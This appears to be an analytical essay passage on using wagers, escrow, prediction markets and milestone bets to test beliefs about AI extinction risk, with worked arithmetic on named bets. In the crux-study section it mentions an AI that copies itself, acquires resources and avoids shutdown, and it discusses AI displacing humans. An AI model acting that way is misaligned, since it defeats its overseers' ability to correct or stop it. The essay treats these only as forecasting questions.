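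A person might also take the pessimist's side because he expects AI to go well. Chow and colleagues argue that the prospect of transformative AI should push up real interest rates whether or not the AI turns out to be safe. In one of their calculations, a rise in annual growth from 2% to 30%, known in advance, raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. At 31%, Colbourn could turn Caplan's $250 into about $736 in four years, pay back the $500 and keep the rest. Someone who was certain of a boom and saw no danger in it should therefore be as eager to take Caplan's money as someone who expected to die. Taking the bet doesn't show whether a person thinks AI is dangerous, which is the only thing the bet was meant to test.

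Colbourn probably had all of these motives to some degree. He was open about most of them, and that openness is more informative than the bet itself. To infer his credence from his acceptance of the bet, an observer would need to know what Colbourn could borrow, what he expected to earn and how much he valued the attention, and would have to take his word for most of it.

### What the optimist reveals

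Caplan's acceptance of the bet shows even less about how likely he thinks extinction is. He saves a large part of his income, so if he hadn't paid Yudkowsky $100, he would probably have invested it. If the world then ended, the investment would be as worthless to him as Yudkowsky's promise. He therefore only has to compare the two if the world survives, in which case he expects $200 from Yudkowsky or perhaps $129 to $189 from his savings. Like someone selling tickets on extinction, he could accept even if he privately expected the world to end, as long as he would otherwise have saved the money. Caplan nearly said this himself when he remarked that he would have bet at the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it ended.

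Caplan does have to believe that Yudkowsky will pay. If Caplan's savings earn 2%, the bet is worthwhile as long as he thinks he has at least a 65% chance of being paid in a world that survives. If they earn 5%, he needs about a 94% chance. Ted Sanders, another commenter on the 2017 post, thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. A reader named Sam added that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor might depend on how firmly he believed in doom.

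Grilo calculated in advance that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000 on average, because at a 5% return his €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by the time Colbourn had to pay. If he had thought there was a 30% chance of extinction but a 90% chance of payment otherwise, he would still have expected to receive 63%. He could therefore have accepted the bet without believing the risk was as low as one in ten million a year. But he had to trust Colbourn, and he said he went ahead because of what he knew about him and what Colbourn had told him.

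## Securing payment and waiting years for it

Grilo trusted Colbourn, but most optimists would be lending to someone they hardly know. The pessimist may be unable or unwilling to repay when the debt falls due. A sincere pessimist is a worse borrower than one who is exaggerating, because someone who expects the world to end before 2030 has little reason to save for 2030 or to care about her reputation then. When one effective altruist raised this worry with Colbourn, he answered that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed". He added that he would behave the same way at 90%, because people grabbing short-term gains at everyone's expense had created the danger from AI.

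### Ways to secure the debt

Colbourn discussed several kinds of security with people who wanted to bet against him. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums involved, but he didn't expect strangers to take his word for it.

The usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the money and pays it to the winner. Both sides have to trust the holder, and neither can use the money in the meantime. A simpler version is an investment account that both bettors pay into. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who has made many long-term bets, writes in *Long Term Bets* that this helps somewhat, although the other person could still cheat or disappear. For most of his own bets, he confirms the terms by email and relies on trust.

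Colbourn could also have given the optimist a charge on his rental house, meaning a legal claim to be paid out of its value, like a mortgage lender's. One person said he would seriously consider betting $1,000 to $10,000 on those terms. But Colbourn had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

His cryptocurrency was another possibility. A smart contract, a program that holds coins and releases them automatically, can secure a debt without a court. But the coins may lose most of their value before the debt falls due, so the borrower has to pledge more than she owes. To cover $20,000 even after a 75% fall in price, she would have to lock up coins worth $80,000.

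Repaying in instalments reduces the lender's risk without collateral. He gets some of his money back early and soon finds out whether the borrower keeps her promises. But a pessimist who borrows this way has the money for less time.

### A gift deed instead of a bet

Colbourn agreed to pay in instalments in 2025, when another effective altruist donated $5,000 to PauseAI US at his request. In return, he promised the donor, or a charity of the donor's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on the date it is due. If the donor gave the money in July 2025, Colbourn is paying about 25% a year above inflation, compared with the 21% he promised Grilo. With savings that earn 5%, he would break even if the chance of a catastrophe that cancelled the payments were about 16% a year.

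The agreement is a conditional gift. Many legal systems won't enforce a private bet, but courts in the English tradition will usually enforce a promise to give money if the giver makes it in a formal deed. The donor published a template, drafted by Tyrone-Jay Barugh, because doubts about enforcement had been holding back similar deals. The donor also warned that it was the easiest option to arrange, not the most likely to stand up in court. A judge might well decide that a gift promised in return for an earlier donation, and dependent on the survival of a billion people, is really a bet. Even a valid deed only gives the donor a right to sue, which won't help much if Colbourn has run out of money.

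Colbourn was looking for more such agreements, each for $10,000 to $250,000 and lasting about five years. He preferred donors who would not otherwise have supported PauseAI. One reader who liked the terms thought of them as a "donation trade" rather than a wager, because the donor would help reduce AI risk and later have more to give to a favourite charity. Someone who values PauseAI's work for its own sake might accept without being very confident that humanity will survive. The deed also covers a different event from Colbourn's other bets, because he would owe nothing after a disaster of any kind that killed about seven people in eight.

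### What security costs the pessimist

Suppose Nora receives $10,000 from an optimist and promises to repay $20,000 in four years. The optimist doesn't trust her, so he insists that she put the full $20,000 in escrow. She has to add $10,000 of her savings to the $10,000 he gave her, which leaves her with $10,000 less to spend during those four years than if she had refused. The optimist takes the $20,000 if people survive, and otherwise it is still in escrow when she dies. She should therefore refuse even if she is certain of extinction.

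She could offer to secure only part of the debt. The table ignores interest.

| Nora puts in escrow | Change in what she can spend before the date | What the optimist can be sure of getting if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $10,000 more | nothing |
| $5,000 | $5,000 more | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | none | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 less | $20,000 |

Every extra dollar that Nora can spend is a dollar of the optimist's money that he may not get back. Interest reduces the amount she must deposit but doesn't remove this conflict. If the escrow account earns 5% a year, she needs to put in only about $16,450 to have $20,000 after four years, but that is still $6,450 more than she received. To gain from a fully secured bet, she would have to owe less than the $12,155 that $10,000 would grow to in savings. But then the optimist would earn more by leaving his money in savings. As long as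 both can earn the same interest, no fully secured prepaid bet can benefit them both financially.

A house is a partial exception, because Nora can live in it while it secures her debt. But a bank charging 5% a year would lend her about $16,450 on the same claim, so she would need the optimist's $10,000 only if banks had turned her down, as they had turned down Colbourn.

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen described this conflict as a dilemma: if the pessimist spends the money, the optimist has no reason to expect repayment, and if the pessimist saves it, she only locks up her capital until the end of the world. Lermen also thought she would have too little time to get much use from the money. This is less convincing, since PauseAI could start spending Grilo's €10,000 at once. Lermen suggested betting on AI policy instead.

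One reader replied to Lermen that the pessimist could have an extra year to pay after the bet was settled. She could then spend everything expecting doom and, if she was wrong, use the year to earn what she owed. Another reader couldn't see how this differed from settling the bet a year later. Financially there is almost no difference, because the optimist couldn't collect if everyone died during the extra year. The delay would help a pessimist who had a good income but no savings. But it gives the optimist no security, and if he stood to double his money in four years, waiting five would cut his annual return from 19% to 15%.

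### Stakes held by a foundation

Escrow works much better when the winner of a bet can collect, because neither side needs the money early. The Long Now Foundation, an American non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, has run a service called Long Bets since 2002. *The Rules of Long Bets* requires a bet to last at least two years and each side to donate at least $200 to the foundation when they make it. The foundation invests the money, keeps half the growth, and gives the rest to a charity chosen by the winner. If the bettors disagree about the result or have died, the foundation decides who won. Treating the stakes as donations also helps the bets comply with American laws against private gambling.

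Neither bettor can avoid paying, so counterparty risk, the chance that the loser doesn't pay, almost disappears. The foundation says it cannot legally guarantee that the money will reach the winner's charity, but its reputation depends on the money getting there. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* reports that the foundation had judged several bets by 2013, including one on whether Russia would become the world leader in software. The service is less useful for testing a p(doom). It allows only even odds, and someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance should refuse to bet on it at those odds. There would also be no charity to pay after an extinction.

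Waiting also costs money. Kaufman calculates in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) that if two people stake $1,000 each for ten years and the fund grows by 7% a year, the winner's charity gets about $2,967. Investing $1,000 for charity without betting would yield $1,967. A bettor who cares only about how much his charity receives should therefore bet only if he is at least 66% sure of winning. The threshold may be higher in practice. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, considers a return of 3% optimistic, given the fund's conservative investments and the foundation's share. At 3%, the bettor would have to be 73% sure if he could still earn 7% by investing the money himself.

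Bettors can reduce this cost by putting the stakes in a better investment. In 2007 Warren Buffett bet the firm Protégé Partners that a selection of hedge funds would not outperform the S&P 500 share index over ten years. According to Sheen's *Buffett wins $1m hedge fund performance bet*, each side initially put $320,000 into a zero-coupon Treasury bond, which is sold at a discount and pays its full value at maturity. The combined $640,000 had to grow by about 4.6% a year to reach $1 million in ten years. Buffett won, and the money went to a charity for girls in Omaha.

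### Kapor and Kurzweil's bet on 2029

The first Long Bet was about AI. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. In the test, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. Kapor argued in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) that a machine without a body or feelings could not learn what people know from experience and never write down. Kurzweil expected exponential progress in computing and brain scanning to make human-level AI possible well within 30 years. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

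*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out a demanding procedure. Three judges each interview the computer and each of three people for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as those of two of the people.

Neither man has won yet, although AI systems already pass shorter tests. In one experiment with five-minute conversations, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models have also passed in 15-minute conversations, but the interviews in the bet last two hours. On Metaculus, 525 forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

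If both men could have earned 7% elsewhere and cared only about the money for their charities, each would have needed to be 86% sure of winning to tie up his stake for 27 years. Accepting such a long bet at even odds would then be strong evidence of confidence. But the bet also publicized their views from the first day, and they may have valued that more than the money.

### Prices of distant events

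Waiting has a different effect on a prediction market, where people can trade contracts on an event at any price. Suppose a contract trades at 10 cents and pays $1 if an impossible event happens within nine years. A trader who knows the event is impossible can bet against it by putting up 90 cents and get $1 back after nine years, a return of about 1.2% a year. If he could earn 4% elsewhere, he would do better to invest there and leave the contract overpriced.

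He gains by betting against the contract only if the amount he puts up would grow to less than $1 in nine years at 4%. The break-even amount is $1 / 1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, so he won't bet until the contract's price is above 30 cents. For an interest rate r and a wait of T years, the threshold price is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T dollars. At 4%, it is about 4 cents for a one-year contract and 54 cents for a 20-year one.

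A buyer loses interest on his money too. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance should pay at most 7 cents for the nine-year contract, and should bet against it only above 37 cents. Between those prices, he has no financial reason to trade, so the market doesn't reflect his opinion. An exchange could solve this by paying 4% interest on the money traders have put up.

Buyers should pay nothing for a contract on human extinction, because they can't collect their winnings. People who bet against extinction still stop once the price falls to 30 cents, whatever their credence, since extinction would also wipe out money they had invested elsewhere. So even a price of 25 cents is no evidence that traders think extinction is likely. The two effects push the price in opposite directions, but this widens the range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct rather than making the price accurate.

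### Forecasts that can come true early

Impatience can also distort forecasts made without any stake. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives the example of a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game. A forecaster estimates Alice's chance of winning the series and is paid for accuracy as soon as the result is known. The payment comes right after the second game if Alice wins it, but only after the third if she loses the series.

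Let q be the forecaster's credence that Alice will win the series, e the chance that she wins it in the second game, and r the extra value of being paid after the second game instead of the third. The best-paid report under the usual quadratic scoring rule is then

(q + er) / (1 + er)

If each game is a coin toss, q is 75% and e is 50%. A forecaster who values the earlier payment 10% more should report 76%, and one who values it 50% more should report 80%. If the question were whether Bob would win, both forecasters should report a number that is too low.

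Impatience also leads forecasters to predict earlier dates. Suppose a technology is certain to arrive within 20 years and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. In the continuous version of the model, a forecaster who discounts future rewards by 5% a year should report a 62% chance that it arrives in the first ten years, although he believes the chance is 50%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in Metaculus questions settled by August 2024. They compared 775 questions whose answers were due on a scheduled date, such as election results, to 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Metaculus rewards its users mostly with reputation points, which it awards when each question is settled. The main analysis covered 202 forecasters who had answered many questions of both kinds. It compared each person's forecasts with that person's other forecasts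 and adjusted for differences in topic.

For scheduled events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9%. For unscheduled events that happened equally often, it was 36.4%. The gap was larger for more likely events. Forecasters gave an average of 79% to unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time.

A general tendency to overestimate change could produce the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann think impatience is more likely, because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions about whether something would not happen. They also suspect that the full incentive is stronger than the results suggest, since people like to be honest and may not notice how the scoring rewards them. But impatience alone could raise a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4% only if the forecaster valued points now at least 17% more than points at the deadline. Something else probably contributes, because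 that is a lot of impatience about reputation points when half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead.

The effect could be larger for forecasts about AI, which often look years ahead. Someone who correctly predicts a dramatic new capability or a disaster with survivors gets credit when it happens, whereas someone who correctly predicts that nothing will happen has to wait until the deadline. But nobody would be left to credit someone who correctly predicted extinction. Impatience for rewards might therefore lead people to exaggerate the risk of smaller AI disasters, but it is a poor explanation for a high p(doom) that refers to extinction.

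Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. Organisers could increase rewards over time, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster was. They could correct forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing how much people had distorted them. They could stop rewarding forecasters, but that would remove a reason to be careful, and people would still care about their reputations. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether an event will have happened by a fixed date and pay nobody until then. If the date is decades away, though, forecasters may not care enough about the reward to give the question much thought.

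## Betting on earlier milestones

People who can't usefully bet on extinction can bet on a milestone, an observable event that should happen before any catastrophe, such as an AI winning a gold medal in a mathematics competition. Both bettors should still be alive afterwards, so the winner can spend the money. But the result helps settle their disagreement about AI risk only if they assigned different probabilities to the event.

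Suppose Nora gives some event a 60% chance of happening by 2030 and an optimist gives it 40%. If they bet $1 each at even odds, each expects to gain 20 cents. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Nora's general view of AI is right and a 90% chance that the optimist's is. If the event happens, he should raise her 10% to about 14%:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 14%

If the event doesn't happen, he should lower his probability that Nora is right to about 7%. She would have to win six such bets in a row, on unrelated events, before he thought her more likely to be right than the optimist. If she had said 90% and the optimist 10%, one win would bring him to 50%. If both had said 95%, they would have had nothing to bet on, and he would stay at 10% whatever happened.

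The event also has to come while money is still useful. If Nora thinks extinction would follow within weeks of the first superintelligence, she gains little by winning a bet on its arrival. She would do better to bet on an earlier, less dramatic event, but many optimists expect such events too.

### The search for questions that divide the two sides

The Forecasting Research Institute spent two months in 2023 looking for suitable questions. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, superforecasters had put it at 0.38%, and neither group had persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

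The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks, both groups read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

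The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts and gave four a more thorough treatment. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

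The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

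One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

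A question about an earlier milestone can test a p(doom) only if people disagree about the likely answer and the answer would change at least one person's estimate of extinction risk. Two people who both give METR's finding a 20% chance can't bet against each other on it, even if it would greatly alarm one of them and leave the other unmoved. People who disagree about next year's unemployment rate might bet heavily on it without the result changing anyone's view of extinction risk.

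Near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes. One reason is that both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought the world usually changes slowly, and no event before 2030 was likely to disprove those views.

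This was a small study of people chosen for their disagreement, and they made their forecasts in 2023, so other people might find better questions now. But it suggests caution about the bets people have actually made, because nearly all are about capabilities or the economy.

### Medals, exams and dishwashers

The best-known milestone bet was between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both fear AI. In November 2021 they compared forecasts on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out what each would win.

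Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given success twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI succeeded, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% chance of failure was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought hard about the question, so readers could reasonably adjust their trust by less.

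Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard. Christiano had said in advance that this would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He said he would raise these estimates less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and the medal-winning systems all failed on problem 6.

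Neither man thought this was the ideal question. Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought many other questions were more relevant to their real dispute, but they couldn't find one they disagreed on. Yudkowsky listed some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could win only when the end was too close for four more years of growth. By 2025, one reader said they had lost track of what the disagreement was about.

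In April 2022 Barnett, who later made the exam bet with Caplan, and another AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, challenged a whole community. Somebody had claimed on LessWrong that there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by a set date:

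- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- a score above 80% on a set of difficult programming problems
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using about $1 billion worth of computing hardware, or an equally extreme amount of computation
- a robot that can load and empty a dishwasher and put away the dishes at close to human speed
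- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles

One reader bet Barnett and Besiroglu $500 at even odds that at least two of the milestones would be reached by January 2026. Another staked $1,500 against their $500 that at least two would be reached by 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December.

Barnett later criticized himself harshly. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH problems, and when he looked at the problems himself, he judged that about 80% needed only routine calculation. The programming test had a flaw that let incorrect programs pass. He still thought his prediction about the dishes had been right.

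His exam bet with Caplan went better for him. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid in advance. After GPT-4 got its first A, Caplan still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and refused to concede. He had expected a C that year and a B three years later. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, also gave it an A, but not by enough to be sure that it could manage five out of six. Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* makes this less likely, since it reports 74 marks out of 90 on an exam from autumn 2023, when an A took 50. (If either man dies before the bet is settled, Caplan's heirs keep the $500, so it would be a poor bet for anybody who expected AI to kill them both first.)

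The writer Scott Alexander, who defended the sincerity of people who warn about AI, made a smaller bet in June 2022, staking $100 that AI would learn within three years to arrange the elements of a picture as instructed. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast reports that he won.

In a harder test, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list four tasks that ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film, and two that experts can do, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage therefore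 needs AI to do at least two of those four to win. An early 2025 forecast on Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should want to be at least 91% sure of winning. But both have promised to donate the same amounts even if they win, to charities they choose themselves. Brundage would give up only the choice of charity by losing, so the stakes are much weaker evidence of his confidence than they look. Marcus asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

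### Unemployment and growth

Other bettors have bet on whether AI changes the economy rather than on what it can do. In May 2025, Grilo made such a bet with the superforecaster David Manheim (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*). Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. The bet favors Manheim if the chance of such high unemployment is above one in three.

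Manheim said he expected AI to advance quickly but was also pessimistic about American economic policy and worried about a recession. He could therefore win for reasons unrelated to AI. He also thought the odds were nearly fair and said he was betting mainly to put his views on record. One reader objected that people learn more from bets that each side considers very profitable.

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years*, published in February 2026, the essayist Freddie deBoer offered to bet that the American economy would stay basically normal. He set extreme thresholds to try to keep an ordinary recession from deciding the bet. He thought a wager was the only way left to get people to take scepticism seriously. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic statistics because people can measure them, whereas terms like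 AGI let believers keep changing their predictions.

DeBoer would win only if all his conditions held on 14 February 2029. The LessWrong user zeshen reproduces many of them. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, total inflation-adjusted output must be between 30% below and 35% above its 2026 level, and no official category of occupation may have lost half its jobs. Other conditions cover wages and inequality. DeBoer would count an unemployment rate of 17% as normal, although it would be the worst since the Great Depression.

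The bet was risky for deBoer even with such generous limits. zeshen, who otherwise sided with him, thought at least one small occupation could easily lose half its jobs. Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61% chance of winning if Alexander had accepted the original terms. With 12 independent conditions, each 96% likely to hold, he would win 61% of the time. Alexander could therefore have won because of a quirk in employment statistics, so a refusal would also have been hard to interpret.

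The largest of these bets avoids that problem by using a single number. In an August 2026 post on X, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet about explosive growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the agreement. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 between them, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with an earlier peak, a rebound from a recession would not count. The bettors also agreed to divide output by the number of humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

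The bet implies a 20% chance of a boom, but a dollar may be worth less after such a boom. If it is worth half as much to MacAskill's side, the bet makes sense for them only if they think the chance of a boom is at least one in three. Under the same assumption, Moll's side could accept even if they thought a boom was 30% likely, since they would be paying out when they could best afford it. Nobody has put money in escrow, so all five are relying on one another's reputations until early 2034.

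The table lists the main bets. The third column gives the lowest credence at which betting on the event makes sense, assuming a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens.

| Bet | Event | Break-even credence | Mainly tests | Result or date due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | no money staked | capability and speed | Yudkowsky won |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two readers, 2022 | two of seven milestones by 2026, or by 2030 | 50%, or 75% | capability and speed | both conceded in 2023 |
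| Caplan–Barnett, 2023 | A grades on five of six exams | 50% | capability | January 2029 |
| Marcus–Brundage, 2024 | eight of ten tasks | 91% | capability and speed | end of 2027 |
| Grilo–Manheim, 2025 | unemployment above 8% in 2027 | 33% | economic effect | January 2028 |
| Moll and Ho against MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, 2026 | growth of 15% | 20% | economic effect and speed | early 2034 at the latest |

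People who expected rapid progress won the bets that have ended. That is partly because they can win as soon as the event they predicted happens, while their opponents can win only at the deadline. But the Olympiad bet, Alexander's bet on pictures and the 2026 version of the Barnett–Besiroglu bet would all have ended by now even if AI had stalled, so timing doesn't explain those results. They are good evidence that some informed sceptics underestimated how fast AI would improve. None of the economic bets has reached its deadline.

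### From capability to extinction

These bets were about capabilities, not danger, so how much a win supports a high p(doom) depends on which alternative view the observer is considering. Suppose the observer is choosing between three views of AI, and a milestone has an 80% chance of happening if progress is fast but only a 20% chance if it is slow.

| View | His credence before the milestone | After it happens |
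|---|---|---|
| Progress will be slow | 50% | 20% |
| Progress will be fast and safe | 40% | 64% |
| Progress will be fast and catastrophic | 10% | 16% |

The milestone raises the observer's probability for the pessimistic view by 6 points, and for the view that AI will be powerful and harmless by 24. He still thinks fast progress is four times as likely to be safe as catastrophic, just as he did before the milestone. The milestone is therefore evidence for the pessimist's view over that of someone like Caplan, who expected AI to disappoint, but not over that of an optimist who expected AI to be powerful and harmless.

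A similar argument took place on LessWrong about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. One critic thought it an "immense red flag" that the institute seemed more than 99% sure of doom but made no unusual predictions about anything earlier. A defender replied that pessimists had made many predictions that most people doubted, including that AGI was possible in our lifetimes. Their forecasts looked untestable only when compared with those of optimists who expected the same technology without the disaster, and that comparison made the optimists' forecasts look equally untestable. The defender is right that neither side can show it predicts better than the other until the disaster either happens or doesn't. But this also means the pessimists can't use their successful forecasts to justify 99% confidence against those optimists, and will have to rely on their arguments.

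Barnett shows that someone can lose such a bet and remain unconvinced. Over about two years, he moved his forecast for AI that does very well in college exams from around 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. When a reader told him to accept the claim he had bet against, he answered that regulation or war could delay the transformation long after the software was impressive. He and Besiroglu had designed the bet so that a lack of progress would count heavily against short timelines, but progress would not necessarily prove them. A computer that couldn't play chess would clearly be far from human intelligence, but chess programs beat the world champion decades ago without being close to it. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reports that the bettor's opponent, Michael Vassar, asked how anyone could use a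 win in this kind of bet to change people's minds.

A related limit is that a milestone bet can test someone's sincerity about only some of the beliefs behind their p(doom). Suppose Nora thinks superintelligence is 80% likely by 2035. She thinks the chance of extinction is 60% if it arrives and 10% if it doesn't. Her p(doom) is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. A bet on superintelligence could test the 80%, if she would still have a use for her winnings. It can't test the 60%, which is what she and many optimists disagree about. If she is exaggerating the danger but sincerely expects rapid progress, she can take every milestone bet on offer and expect to profit.

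Bets on smaller harms would come closer to testing beliefs about AI risk. One LessWrong reader offered to bet that by 2050 AI will kill more than 0.001 people per 100,000. That is only about 80 deaths in a world of 8 billion people, so many optimists would agree with the prediction. A threshold of a million deaths would better separate optimists from pessimists, but pessimists who expect AI to kill everyone at once might not expect a smaller disaster first.

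### Who offered and who refused

Most of the public challenges here came from people who expected less from AI. They include deBoer; Barnett and Besiroglu; and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), who challenged Musk over his forecasts in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. *A bet for Samo Burja* is an offer from someone who expected more, an engineer who had left a well-paid job to work on AI safety. After hearing Burja say on a podcast that AGI was probably 20 to 50 years away, he offered to stake $1,000 against $100 that it would arrive within five, so he would have to be 91% sure to expect a profit.

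The offer by Barnett and Besiroglu came closest to testing a whole group. A reader later estimated that dozens or even hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines had seen it, and asked whether the small number of takers reflected "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett was also surprised that so few accepted, because he thought the terms were very good for the takers. But he hadn't noticed how easy some of the milestones were, and he doubted that many readers had.

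The odds also partly explain the lack of response. The claim that prompted the offer gave dangerous AI a chance of just over 30%. Someone who thought the milestones no more likely than that should have refused both versions of the bet, which broke even at 50% and 75%. Barnett argued that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so believers should have thought them much more likely. He was right that they fell well short, but one reader who roughly agreed with the original claim still didn't want the bet. The 2030 version was also a poor investment. Even someone certain of winning would have earned about 3.8% a year above inflation by setting aside $1,500 for nearly eight years to win $500, and pessimists had other uses for the money.

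That reader's silence is weaker evidence than Clara's refusal of a generous personal offer, because people who scroll past a post may not have considered its terms. Accepting a bet doesn't always show that someone expects to win, either. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Another reader thought the arrangement favoured people with long timelines, who can look calm and reasonable while offering bets that their opponents have little reason to want. The complaint is strongest when the event being bet on is close to the catastrophe. Someone replying to a proposed bet on superintelligence, which Metaculus would resolve, imagined that a superintelligence might arrive in 2027 and work quietly for years before anyone recognised it. The person who had predicted it correctly could then lose the bet, and might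 never be paid if it killed people. A later deadline would help with the delay in recognition but not with the risk of never being paid.

### Betting that protective laws will pass

Lermen suggested betting on policies that would make people safer. His examples include a federal moratorium on data centres, an agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI, and a federal AI safety law. A pessimist would bet that such a policy will pass. If it does, she is more likely to live long enough to enjoy her winnings. If it doesn't, she loses money she would probably have had less time to spend.

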